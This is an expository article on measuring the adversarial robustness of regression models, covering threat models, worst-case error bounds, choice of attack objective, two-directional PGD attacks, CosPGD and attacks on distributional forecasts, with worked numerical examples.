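# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of regression models with strong iterative attacks

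## What an adversarial test of a regression model measures

A regression model outputs one or more real numbers, such as the price of a house, the steering angle of a car, or a city's electricity demand for each hour of tomorrow. An adversarial test of such a model searches for small changes to each test input that make the output as wrong as possible, and reports the resulting error. Ordinary testing averages the model's errors on new, unaltered data, which describes its behaviour on typical inputs.

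Some testers worry about an attacker who profits when a price or a risk score comes out wrong. Others have no attacker in mind and want to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A deliberate search can find it much sooner.

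Most of the methods come from research on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and especially on image classifiers. Nguyen and Raff (2018) found little work on regression in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*. Zhang and Frank (2026) still describe it as less explored than classification in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*.

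Strong attacks usually rely on gradients. For a model f and an input x, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output rises as each input feature increases while the others stay fixed. Training adjusts a model's parameters using gradients with respect to those parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, because this gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest.

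### The threat model and the budget

A regression model's error under attack means little unless the tester states the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker's goal may be to cause the largest possible error in either direction, to cause only an overestimate (such as too high a dose), or to push the output close to a chosen value. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack only queries its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker has full knowledge, since nobody can count on keeping a design secret. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

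What the attacker may change is usually a matter of size. The attacker starts from a clean input x and adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes with one entry per feature. The budget ε caps the size of δ under some norm, that is, some rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. Two norms dominate:

- Under the ℓ∞ norm the size of δ is its largest single entry, so every feature may move by up to ε, all of them at once.
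- Under the ℓ2 norm the size of δ is its ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so the features share one allowance and a large move in one leaves less for the rest.

The same ε therefore allows very different amounts of change under the two norms, so results at equal ε are not comparable. If all d features move by ε, the perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d, which is 100ε for an input with 10,000 features. A single ε also makes no sense on raw data where one column holds square metres and another holds a number of rooms, so Nguyen and Raff normalise every input variable before allowing each to move by 0.1.

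Real attackers need not stay within a norm budget. Carlini and colleagues call these budgets a highly limited description of real threats, but they defend using them because the limits are precise enough to test against and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes.

### Worst-case error, and why an attack can only bound it from below

With a budget in place, the quantity of interest has a short definition. The worst-case error at an input x is

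max |f(x + δ) − y|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the reference value for measuring error, and the simplest choice is the true outcome. The difference f(x + δ) − y is the residual. Squaring the residual instead of taking its absolute value changes the reported error but not which perturbation is worst, because the larger of two absolute errors also has the larger square. Averaging the worst-case error over many test inputs gives a figure for the whole model, called adversarial risk.

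We usually cannot compute this maximum exactly for a neural network, because there are infinitely many permitted perturbations, the output varies over them in complicated ways, and a search tries only a few. If an attack returns a perturbation δ′ within the budget, its error |f(x + δ′) − y| is one of the values over which the maximum runs. Every such attack, good or bad, therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, which may be much larger.

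A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. A perturbation that pushes the error to 5 proves that the worst-case error is at least 5, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. If a search never gets past 0.5, either the model is robust or the search was poor, and the result alone can't show which. As *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains, average error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of expected error, but average error under a particular attack is a downward-biased estimate of the true adversarial risk. The paper calls this gap the model's obscurity to that attack.

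A weak attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues attacked an image classifier that cleaned each picture with a denoising network before classifying it. The defended model had kept 75% accuracy under the original evaluation, but their stronger search reduced it to 0% within the same budget. Although this example comes from classification, the reasoning doesn't depend on class labels. In regression too, an attack gives only a lower bound on how far the output can move within the budget. Proving a limit requires a certificate, which gives an upper bound on that movement.

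### The linear model, where the answer is exact

One family of regression models needs no search. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products: f(x) = xᵀβ, where β is the list of coefficients. (A constant term changes nothing below.) Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the exact formula for its worst-case error:

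|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖_q

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. For an ℓ∞ limit, the dual is the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

The residual on the clean input is r = xᵀβ − y. A perturbation δ adds δᵀβ to the output, so the new error is |r + δᵀβ|, which is at most |r| + |δᵀβ|.

The next step is to find the largest possible |δᵀβ|. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each product δⱼβⱼ is at most ε|βⱼ| in absolute value, so |δᵀβ| is at most ε‖β‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, it is at most ε‖β‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

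Finally, some perturbation reaches the limit, so the bound is an equality. For ℓ∞, this perturbation moves every feature by the full ε, up where its coefficient is positive and down where it is negative. For ℓ2, it is a step of length ε along β. Both perturbations change sign if r is negative, so that the output moves away from y. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) describes the same best ℓ2 attack.

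Take β = (2, −1, 0.5) and a clean input for which the model predicts 3.0 while the true value is 2.6. With ε = 0.1 the results are:

| Budget | Worst perturbation | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 3.35 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 3.23 | 0.63 |

The ℓ1 norm of β is 3.5, which adds 0.35 to the error. The ℓ2 norm is about 2.29, which adds about 0.23. An attack that moved only the first feature would reach an error of 0.60 under either budget, which is an error the model can make but an underestimate of the worst case. An attack with the wrong sign would reduce the error. For example, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers the output to 2.65 and the error to 0.05.

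The formula also shows why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Suppose a linear model has d features, all with coefficients of the same size b. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the output by εdb, because every feature's contribution has the same sign. Uniform random noise within the same limits mostly cancels out, so its typical shift (one standard deviation) is εb√(d/3). At 10,000 features, the worst shift is about 173 times the typical random one. This effect doesn't require a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues note that linear models served as a counterexample to the early idea that nonlinearity causes adversarial vulnerability.

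For a linear model the gradient is β everywhere, so one step along its sign, with the direction set by the residual, reaches the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A neural network's gradient changes from point to point. Its worst-case error near x is roughly |f(x) − y| + ε‖∇f(x)‖_q, with the local gradient in place of β, but this estimate can be too high or too low if the function curves within the perturbation budget. Strong attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

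### What changes when the output is a number

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it makes the label wrong, which means moving the input across a decision boundary, a surface in input space where the chosen label switches. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that even the largest output change an attacker can cause may leave the class unchanged, whereas an attack on a regression model maximises the change in the output. A correctly classified input often has a small region around it in which no perturbation changes the label. A regression model has no comparable region in which the output stays the same, unless the output is locally flat. Wherever the gradient is not zero, even a tiny perturbation can increase the error slightly.

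Studies that attack regression models have had to define success themselves. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to deviate by at least a chosen amount. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which concerns models that read brain signals, an attack succeeds when the output is at least t above the true value or, in the opposite version, at least t below it. The tester chooses t. Such a threshold is a tolerance (τ), and its value can determine whether an attack counts as a success. In the linear example, the ℓ∞ attack moves the output by 0.35, which is a success at τ = 0.3 and a failure at τ = 0.5. Other studies define no success event. The attack in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), on models that rate the emotions in a piece of music, moves the ratings as far as possible from those that human annotators gave.

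Regression errors also have no common upper limit, whereas a classifier's accuracy can't fall below zero. Some regression outputs have natural limits, such as the steering angles Zhang and Frank give as an example, but many don't. A continuous model can't produce an infinite error within a finite budget, but the tester may not know beforehand how large the maximum error could be. Reporting only that a model failed therefore leaves out how large its errors became. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes an attack on an undefended model for a wine dataset that raised the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.75 to over 15.

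Classification and regression differ most in how a correct model should respond to a small change in its input. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so a good classifier's label should not change. But a slightly larger house is worth slightly more, so a good regression model should predict a slightly higher price. Nguyen and Raff argue that in regression any change in the input should be expected to change the response, and that penalising every change in the output forces a model to underfit. Their ideal model's output changes as much as the true value does.

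### The assumption that the true value stays fixed

Worst-case error compares the model's output at the changed input, f(x + δ), with the true value at the original input, y, even though the true value may also change. Testers use y because they rarely know the true value at any other input. Uesato and colleagues justify this for labels by keeping ε so small that the correct label cannot change. Nguyen and Raff also assume that the true value stays the same in regression, but concede in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true".

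How much harm a shift in the model's prediction does depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a corrupted record, such as a faulty sensor reading or a doctored form, the true value stays the same. For example, a patient's correct dose does not change when someone mistypes her weight. If the perturbation represents a real change in what the record describes, the true value changes too, and part of the measured "error" is a correct change in the prediction.

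Suppose that β = (2, −1, 0.5) also describes the true relationship, with no noise, so the model is right at every input, including perturbed ones. The formula still gives it a worst-case error of 0.35. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) analyzes linear models when the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the true value stays fixed. The true coefficients give the lowest adversarial risk up to an ℓ2 budget of about 0.80. Beyond about 1.25, a model with all coefficients set to zero has the lowest risk, even though it returns the same prediction for every input.

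Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, compare this convention with one in which the attacker shifts the distribution of the inputs and the true outcomes change accordingly. That version is fairer to a responsive model, but the tester must know the true relationship, which is seldom possible outside simulations. Peng and Yang also prove a limit on how far the true value can move. If the true function is reasonably smooth, the limit is proportional to the budget. For rougher functions, it shrinks more slowly than the budget does.

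Suppose that domain knowledge rules out a change of more than 0.2 in the true value within the perturbation budget. If an attack produces an error of 0.75 against the old value, the error against the new value is at least 0.55. If the true value could change by 0.75 or more, the tester cannot conclude that the model made a mistake. Measuring error against the old value is therefore safe for perturbations that corrupt only the record, and for real changes whose effect on the true value is small compared with the measured error. It is unsafe for large budgets on features that drive the outcome, which are common in tabular data. In the Boston housing data, one of the datasets that Nguyen and Raff use, the inputs describe actual neighbourhoods and the output is the median home value, which need not stay the same when the neighbourhood changes.

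## Choosing what the attack should maximise

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation by maximising an objective, which is a function of the model's output. A gradient-based search uses only the slope of the objective at its current point, so it can end at a poor perturbation even if the objective ranks every perturbation correctly. The natural objective is the error that the tester will report, but with regression models it can mislead the search in two ways. A tester can avoid both by using the output f itself as the objective.

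### The objectives in use

Nguyen and Raff maximise the squared error against the true value, (f(x + δ) − y)². Absolute error is the other standard choice. Both require the true value, which testers often lack. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* replaces y with the model's own clean prediction, f(x), and gives the example of colouring grey-scale photographs, where the true colours are generally unknown. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, make the same substitution for forecasts because the future values don't exist yet when the attack runs. The objective becomes (f(x + δ) − f(x))², which measures how far the output moves, regardless of whether the clean prediction was accurate. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* uses the unsquared distance from the clean prediction. It subtracts this distance from a required minimum deviation,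 a constant that doesn't affect the gradient.

An attacker who wants a particular output minimises the distance to a target t instead. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) add a goal between these extremes. They worry that an attack with no limit on the damage may produce a forecast so unrealistic that someone notices. Their "semi-targeted" attack therefore maximises the error while keeping the forecast between a lower and an upper bound. Its objective is the error minus a penalty of 1,000 times a measure of how far the forecast lies outside the bounds.

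*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* instead fixes the error and searches for the smallest perturbation that raises the output to at least y + t. The simplest objectives are f, for an attack that raises the output, and −f, for one that lowers it.

### With one output, the loss only sets the direction

For a model with a single output, these objectives differ much less than they seem to, because the chain rule makes the gradient of any loss that depends on δ only through the output a scalar multiple of ∇f. In the table, f and ∇f are both taken at the current point x + δ.

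| Objective to maximise | Its gradient |
|---|---|
| Squared error against y | 2(f − y) ∇f |
| Absolute error against y | sign(f − y) ∇f |
| Squared distance from the clean prediction | 2(f − f(x)) ∇f |
| Minus the squared distance to a target t | 2(t − f) ∇f |
| The output f | ∇f |
| Minus the output, −f | −∇f |

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, usually discards the length of the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget it moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and under an ℓ2 budget it divides the gradient by its length. Either way, multiplying ∇f by a positive factor doesn't change the step, and multiplying it by a negative one reverses it. Squared and absolute error therefore produce the same attack. The size of the factor matters only if the attack takes steps proportional to the gradient. Under squared error, a residual of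 0.01 then makes the step 100 times smaller than a residual of 1 would.

With the error-based objectives, the attack also keeps moving the output f in the same direction as the first step did. If the residual is positive, the step raises f, which makes the residual larger, so the next step pushes f up again. This holds as long as the steps are small enough for each one to raise f.

### An attack that never moves

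Suppose an attack maximises squared distance from the clean prediction and starts at the clean input, δ = 0. The gradient there is 2(f(x) − f(x))∇f(x), which is zero for every model. The sign of zero is zero, so the first step leaves δ unchanged, and so does every later step.

The attack starts at the minimum of the function it is supposed to maximise, because the output's distance from f(x) is already zero. It returns the clean input, so the error "under attack" equals the clean error and the model looks perfectly robust. Replacing the square with the absolute value doesn't help, because the gradient of the absolute value is undefined at zero and differentiation software commonly returns zero there.

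*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* encounters this problem and fixes it by starting from a random point within the budget. The output at that point usually differs a little from f(x), and the sign of the difference determines whether the attack pushes the output up or down. An attack that maximises squared error against the true value rarely stalls in this way, because the gradient at the start is zero only if the model is exactly right or ∇f is zero.

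### An attack that goes the wrong way

An attack that maximises squared error against the true value pushes the prediction further in the direction of its initial residual, which may be the less damaging direction.

Take a model with one input feature, a true value of 10 and a clean prediction of 10.1. To the right of the clean input the output rises with slope 1. To the left it falls with slope 4. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are full of such corners. With a budget of ε = 0.5 the possibilities are:

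| Perturbation | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| +0.5 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

The residual at the start is +0.1 and both slopes are positive, so the gradient of the squared error points right whichever slope the software uses at the corner. The attack moves to the edge of the budget, δ = +0.5, and reports an error of 0.6. The worst-case error is 1.9, more than three times as large. Extra steps don't help, because the gradient at δ = +0.5 still points right. Nothing in the run looks wrong, because the loss climbs steadily and then levels off, as it would in a successful attack.

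Let r be the initial residual, here positive, and let U and D be the largest rise and fall in the output that the budget allows. Moving up gives an error of r + U, and moving down gives D − r. Moving down therefore gives the larger error, and the residual gives the wrong direction, whenever D − U > 2r. In the example, D − U is 1.5 and 2r is 0.2. For a linear model, U and D are equal, so the residual always gives the right direction, which agrees with the exact formula for linear models. The problem arises when the model is accurate, so that r is small, and its output can move much further one way than the other.

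Outputs with a natural floor often have this shape. For example, a model that cannot predict less than zero might forecast 0.1 megawatts for a wind farm that produces 0.3 megawatts in a calm hour. The residual is negative, so the attack pushes the forecast down, where the error cannot exceed 0.3 megawatts. An attack in the other direction might raise the forecast by many megawatts.

### Why random starts help less in high dimension

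A random start can make the attack succeed in the one-feature example. The attack goes left if the starting point makes the residual negative, which requires 10.1 + 4δ < 10, or δ < −0.025. A uniform start between −0.5 and 0.5 satisfies this 47.5% of the time. The probability that five independent starts all miss is about 4%.

With many features the odds are much worse, because the random changes to individual features mostly cancel out in the output. In a linear model with 1,000 equal coefficients, the output shift from a uniform random start has a standard deviation of 1/√(3 × 1,000), or about 1.8%, of the maximum shift. Even a start far from the clean input therefore usually leaves the residual's sign unchanged.

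In a 1,000-feature version of the worked example, the output depends on the average of the 1,000 changes as it did on the single δ. Each feature may again move by up to 0.5, so the extreme outputs are still 10.6 and 8.1. A random start sends the attack downward only if the average change is below −0.025. That threshold is now 2.7 standard deviations from zero, so this happens about 0.3% of the time. Even 50 restarts would have only about a 14% chance of finding the error of 1.9.

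The clean prediction is a better reference value in this respect. It leaves no initial residual to overcome, so half of the random starts send the attack up and half send it down, whether the model has one feature or 1,000. The tester must never start the attack at δ = 0, but five random restarts miss the downward direction only 3% of the time.

Heinrich and colleagues start PGD at the clean input because a random start made no significant difference in their preliminary tests. One of their models takes high-dimensional weather maps of Germany as input. A random start would seldom change the sign of a residual on inputs like these, so the comparison is weak evidence that the attack was already pushing the prediction in the more damaging direction.

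### Maximise the output, then minimise it

The remedy is to leave the loss out. The worst-case error against the true value is the larger of two quantities:

max f(x + δ) − y and y − min f(x + δ),

with both extremes taken over the permitted perturbations. So the tester runs one attack that maximises f and another that minimises it, and reports the larger error. Neither attack contains a residual that could be zero or have the unhelpful sign, and both can start at the clean input. This doubles the number of gradient computations if the tester runs each attack at full length. A tester with a fixed amount of computing can give half of the restarts to each direction, which is still a better use of them than hoping that a random start flips the residual. Each search can still get stuck, so the result remains a lower bound.

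The same two runs give the largest deviation found from any other reference value. In the example they find outputs of 8.1 and 10.6, so the largest change from the clean prediction is 2.0, downward. They also show which targets the attacker can reach. If f is continuous, its output takes every value between 8.1 and 10.6 as the input moves in a straight line from one perturbed point to the other, and every point on that line is within the budget. A target of 9 is therefore reachable. For a target of 12, the closest output the two attacks found is 10.6. When overestimates and underestimates have different consequences, as with a drug dose, the tester should report both extremes.

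Published work does attack in chosen directions, but usually because the direction is the attacker's goal. Heinrich and colleagues list raising or lowering a forecast among the semi-targeted goals and cite earlier work that biased load forecasts in the attacker's favour. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* studies only upward attacks, on the ground that this loses no generality. The same algebra does apply to downward attacks, but a model may be much easier to push one way than the other.

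A worst-case test needs to try both raising and lowering the prediction at every input. Nguyen and Raff run ten steps of PGD on the squared error, starting from the clean input, so the sign of the initial residual sets the direction for each test input. The errors they report are valid lower bounds on the worst-case error, but a run in the opposite direction might have found larger errors on some inputs.

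### Several outputs

A model that predicts demand for each of the next 24 hours has 24 outputs, and its attacker has more to choose from than up and down. The gradient of the total squared error is now

2(r₁∇f₁ + r₂∇f₂ + … + r_K∇f_K),

where r_k is the residual of output k. Each output pulls the input in its own direction, with a strength proportional to how wrong it already is. With absolute error all outputs pull with equal strength. The two losses can therefore send the attack to different places.

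A small linear model is enough to show this. It has one input feature and two outputs. The first output rises by 3 for each unit of input, the second falls by 1, and the initial residuals are 0.1 and 1.0. The gradient of the absolute error is 3 − 1 = 2, so that attack raises the input. For squared error the weighted sum is 0.1 × 3 − 1.0 × 1 = −0.7, so that attack lowers it. With ε = 0.5 they finish as follows:

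| Attack | Final perturbation | Residuals | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | +0.5 | 1.6, 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.81 |
| Squared error | −0.5 | −1.4, 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.21 |

The attack on squared error finds a larger absolute error than the attack on absolute error does. A tester who reports absolute error and attacks only absolute error would miss the larger error, even though the model is linear.

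The two-directional attack extends to this case. The total absolute error equals the largest value of ±r₁ ± r₂ ± … ± r_K over all choices of signs, so an exhaustive attack would need a separate run for each pattern of signs, or almost 17 million runs for 24 hours. Finding the worst error in any single hour takes only 48 runs, two for each hour. As a compromise, a tester can run only the patterns that matter to the user of the forecast, such as all hours too low, or the evening peak too low and the night too high.

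*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* derives the attack that maximises the total squared change in the outputs when the model is approximately linear within the budget. The change in the output is then Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual outputs. Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation that maximises ‖Jδ‖² is ±εv, where v is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. Both signs give the same squared change under the linear approximation, so the tester has to run the model on both to find which is worse. Under an ℓ∞ budget the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case.

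J is often too large to store. For a network that reproduces colour images of 680 by 480 pixels, it has about 960 billion entries. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) presents a technique for classifiers that might avoid storing it. The technique starts PGD along an approximate top eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which takes two extra gradient computations. On one image classifier, this lowered accuracy under a five-step attack from 7.11% to 4.82%. For squared distance from the clean prediction, the matrix of second derivatives at δ = 0 is 2JᵀJ, so its top eigenvector is v in the formula above. The technique could therefore find a useful starting direction at δ = 0, even though the gradient there is zero.

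### Balancing the outputs: CosPGD

Some models have hundreds of thousands of outputs. An optical-flow model, for example, compares two video frames and predicts each pixel's horizontal and vertical movement. PGD adds up the losses of all pixels, and the total can increase a great deal while some regions hardly change. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) weights each pixel's loss by how closely its prediction already matches the reference value.

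The weight uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let f_i be the prediction at pixel i, y_i its true value, t_i its target and L the ordinary loss for one pixel. The function ψ is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. An untargeted CosPGD attack maximises

Σ cos(ψ(f_i), ψ(y_i)) · L(f_i, y_i),

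so a pixel counts for less as its prediction moves away from the truth. A targeted attack minimises

Σ (1 − cos(ψ(f_i), ψ(t_i))) · L(f_i, t_i),

so a pixel counts for less as it approaches its target. The weights change smoothly during the attack, and the gradient passes through them.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the targeted version on RAFT, a widely used optical-flow network, with a target of no movement anywhere and an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 of the pixel range. They used KITTI 2015, a set of driving scenes, and Sintel, an animated film in a "clean" and a "final" rendering. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and target vectors, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

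| Dataset | PGD, 3 steps | CosPGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps | CosPGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 2015 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Sintel (clean) | 8.3 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Sintel (final) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

CosPGD and PGD perform almost equally well after three steps. After 40, the remaining distance to the target is between 34% and 50% smaller with CosPGD. On all three sets, 20 steps of CosPGD beat 40 steps of PGD, and a step takes about the same time in either attack. Part of the gain may come from PGD being a fairly weak baseline here. In a separate comparison under an ℓ2 budget, CosPGD performed about as well as PCFA, which is designed for optical flow and doesn't weight pixels individually.

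The untargeted results are less clear. On optical flow, the two attacks caused about the same average error, but CosPGD produced a smaller share of outliers. The KITTI benchmark counts a pixel as an outlier if its error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true movement. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that CosPGD spreads moderate changes over more of the image. An attack that concentrated very large errors on a few pixels could produce the same figures, and their interpretation rests on error maps for four sample images. In image deblurring, CosPGD was clearly stronger than PGD on one network and about equally strong on another.

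The untargeted version may be less effective in regression. The weighting idea comes from segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel and a misclassified pixel can't become more wrong. In regression, a pixel's error can keep growing, so an attack that gives less weight to pixels with large errors gives up error that would count towards the score. A targeted attack avoids this problem because it has nothing more to gain from a pixel once the prediction there reaches its target.

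The softmax is also poorly suited to regression because it ignores any amount added equally to all components. Predicted movements of (5, 5) and (0, 0) have the same softmax, so an attack towards zero movement gives a pixel with the prediction (5, 5) zero weight, although that prediction is 7.1 pixels from the target. If a model predicts only one number per pixel, such as depth, the softmax is always 1, so the untargeted formula reduces to ordinary PGD and the targeted objective is zero everywhere.

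### When the model predicts a distribution

Many regression models state their uncertainty as well as a best guess. One common kind predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a normal distribution, and its training loss is the negative log-likelihood:

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

An attack can raise this loss by moving the mean or by changing the stated uncertainty, and the two do different kinds of harm. Suppose the true value is 10 and the clean forecast has μ = 10.1 and σ = 1. The table compares three forecasts an attacker might try to produce. Its last column gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), another standard measure of error for predicted distributions. CRPS reduces to absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

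| Forecast | Negative log-likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: μ = 10.1, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Mean moved: μ = 12, σ = 1 | 2.92 | 1.45 |
| Uncertainty inflated: μ = 10.1, σ = 3 | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty removed: μ = 10.1, σ = 0.02 | 9.51 | 0.09 |

The last forecast has by far the worst likelihood of the four, because its distribution is very narrow and the truth lies five standard deviations away. It also has the best CRPS, since nearly all of its probability is within about 0.15 of the truth. A tester who attacks the likelihood and reports CRPS could therefore conclude that the attack had improved the model.

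The wrong-direction fault also occurs here. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to σ is 1/σ − (y − μ)²/σ³, which is +0.99 at the clean forecast. If the mean stays fixed, a gradient attack increases σ and moves towards the third row of the table. To reach the fourth row, it would have to shrink σ past 0.1, and the loss falls until σ reaches 0.1 and rises only below that.

Quantile forecasts have a similar problem. The outcome should stay below a 0.95 quantile 95% of the time, and a grid operator might hold enough reserve power to cover that quantile. The usual loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the quantile and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls below. Suppose the outcome is 10 and the predicted quantile is 12, so the loss is 0.1. Raising the quantile by 3 increases the loss to 0.25, while lowering it by 3 increases the loss to 0.95 and leaves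 the operator short of power. But because the outcome is below the predicted quantile, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss raises the quantile. If the model is well calibrated, the outcome is below the quantile on about 95% of the test inputs, and on nearly all of these the attack makes the forecast more cautious.

The mean, the standard deviation and each quantile are ordinary numbers, so the tester can raise and lower each in separate runs, as with a single output, and then compute whichever score the user cares about. Lowering σ tests for false confidence, and raising it tests whether an attacker can make the forecast too vague to use. Some forecasting models produce random samples instead of a formula, so the attack has to differentiate through the sampling.

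### The contrast with cross-entropy

Attacks on classifiers also suffer from a badly chosen loss, but for a different reason. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Its usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) writes out the gradient of this loss in terms of the logits, and it simplifies to

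Σ p_m (∇z_m − ∇z_c),

where c is the correct class, the sum runs over the other classes, and p_m and z_m are the probability and the logit of class m. When the classifier is confident and correct, every p_m in the sum is close to zero, and so is the gradient. With two classes whose logits differ by 20, the factor is about two billionths.

In exact arithmetic, such a small factor would not affect a sign step. But computers round, and Lee and Chandrakasan found that in ordinary classifiers with no defence against attacks, the loss often becomes so small that its gradient no longer gives a useful direction. They propose either dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss or aiming the attack at the second most likely class. The second change worked better. On one classifier of small colour images, it cut accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%, and accuracy under the one-step FGSM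 attack from 28.66% to 9.93%. They gave the original PGD attack extra random starts so that both versions used the same number of evaluations.

Squared error doesn't have this problem with confidence, because a regression model with a single output has no confidence estimate. Its gradient factor, 2(f − y), is small when the model is accurate but grows as soon as the attack moves the output away from the true value. Maximising f avoids the small initial gradient factor, because the factor is always 1. When the model predicts a normal distribution, higher confidence makes the gradient factor larger, not smaller as in a classifier. The factor on the gradient of the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so with a residual of 0.1 it is 0.1 when σ = 1 and 250 when σ = 0.02.

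## The iterative search: steps, step size and restarts

Once the tester has chosen an objective, such as the output f or its negative, the attack searches for the permitted perturbation that maximizes it. The simplest method takes one step. A longer search can find much larger errors if the step size, number of steps and starting points suit the model and the budget.

### From one step to many

FGSM computes the gradient at the clean input and moves every feature by the full budget:

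δ = ε · sign(∇f(x)).

A run that lowers the output uses the opposite sign. This step is exact for a linear model but can miss much larger errors on a nonlinear one. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to serve as a strong test. Many defences resist it almost perfectly, some only because the gradient near the clean input points in a useless direction.

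PGD replaces the single large step with many smaller ones. A run that raises the output works like this:

1. Choose a starting perturbation, either δ = 0 or a random point within the budget. Under ℓ∞, a random start draws each feature's change uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g = ∇f(x + δ) at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α. Under ℓ∞, add α · sign(g) to δ. Under ℓ2, add αg/‖g‖₂.
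4. Project δ back into the budget. Under ℓ∞, cut any entry beyond ±ε back to ±ε. Under ℓ2, if δ is longer than ε, multiply every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂.
5. Run the model at x + δ and save δ if the output is the highest so far.
6. Repeat from the gradient computation until the steps run out, then return the saved δ.

Suppose a step produces δ = (0.12, −0.05) and the budget is 0.1. The ℓ∞ projection gives (0.1, −0.05). The ℓ2 length of δ is 0.13, so the ℓ2 projection shrinks both entries and gives about (0.092, −0.038).

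Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, analyse the search as its steps become infinitely small. Inside the budget, the search follows the gradient. When a feature reaches its ℓ∞ limit, the search stops moving that feature and keeps moving the others. Under ℓ2, it slides along the surface of the permitted ball until the gradient points straight outwards. The objective never falls along such a path, but it can fall when steps have a finite length, so the attack has to save the best point instead of returning the last one.

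### Step size, number of steps and budget

An attack that takes N steps of size α can move a feature by at most Nα. It needs ε/α steps to reach the edge of the budget from the clean input, and 2ε/α to cross from one edge to the other. If a tester sets a budget of 0.1 but runs only ten steps of 0.001 starting from the clean input, the effective budget is 0.01.

Steps can also be too long. Under ℓ∞, a step of 2ε or more moves each feature to or past one of its limits, wherever it starts within the budget, and the projection then sets it to that limit. The attack therefore tests only the corners of the permitted region.

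A small example shows both faults. A model has one input feature, its output near the clean input is 10 + 30δ − 500δ², and the tester is looking for overestimates with ε = 0.1. The highest output is 10.45, at δ = 0.03. Ten steps of PGD from the clean input give:

| Step size | Path of δ | Last output | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | jumps between +0.1 and −0.1 | 2.00 | 10.00 (clean input) |
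| 0.025 | ends up alternating between 0.025 and 0.05 | 10.25 | 10.44 |
| 0.004 | ends up alternating between 0.028 and 0.032 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| 0.001 | stops at 0.01, still climbing | 10.25 | 10.25 |

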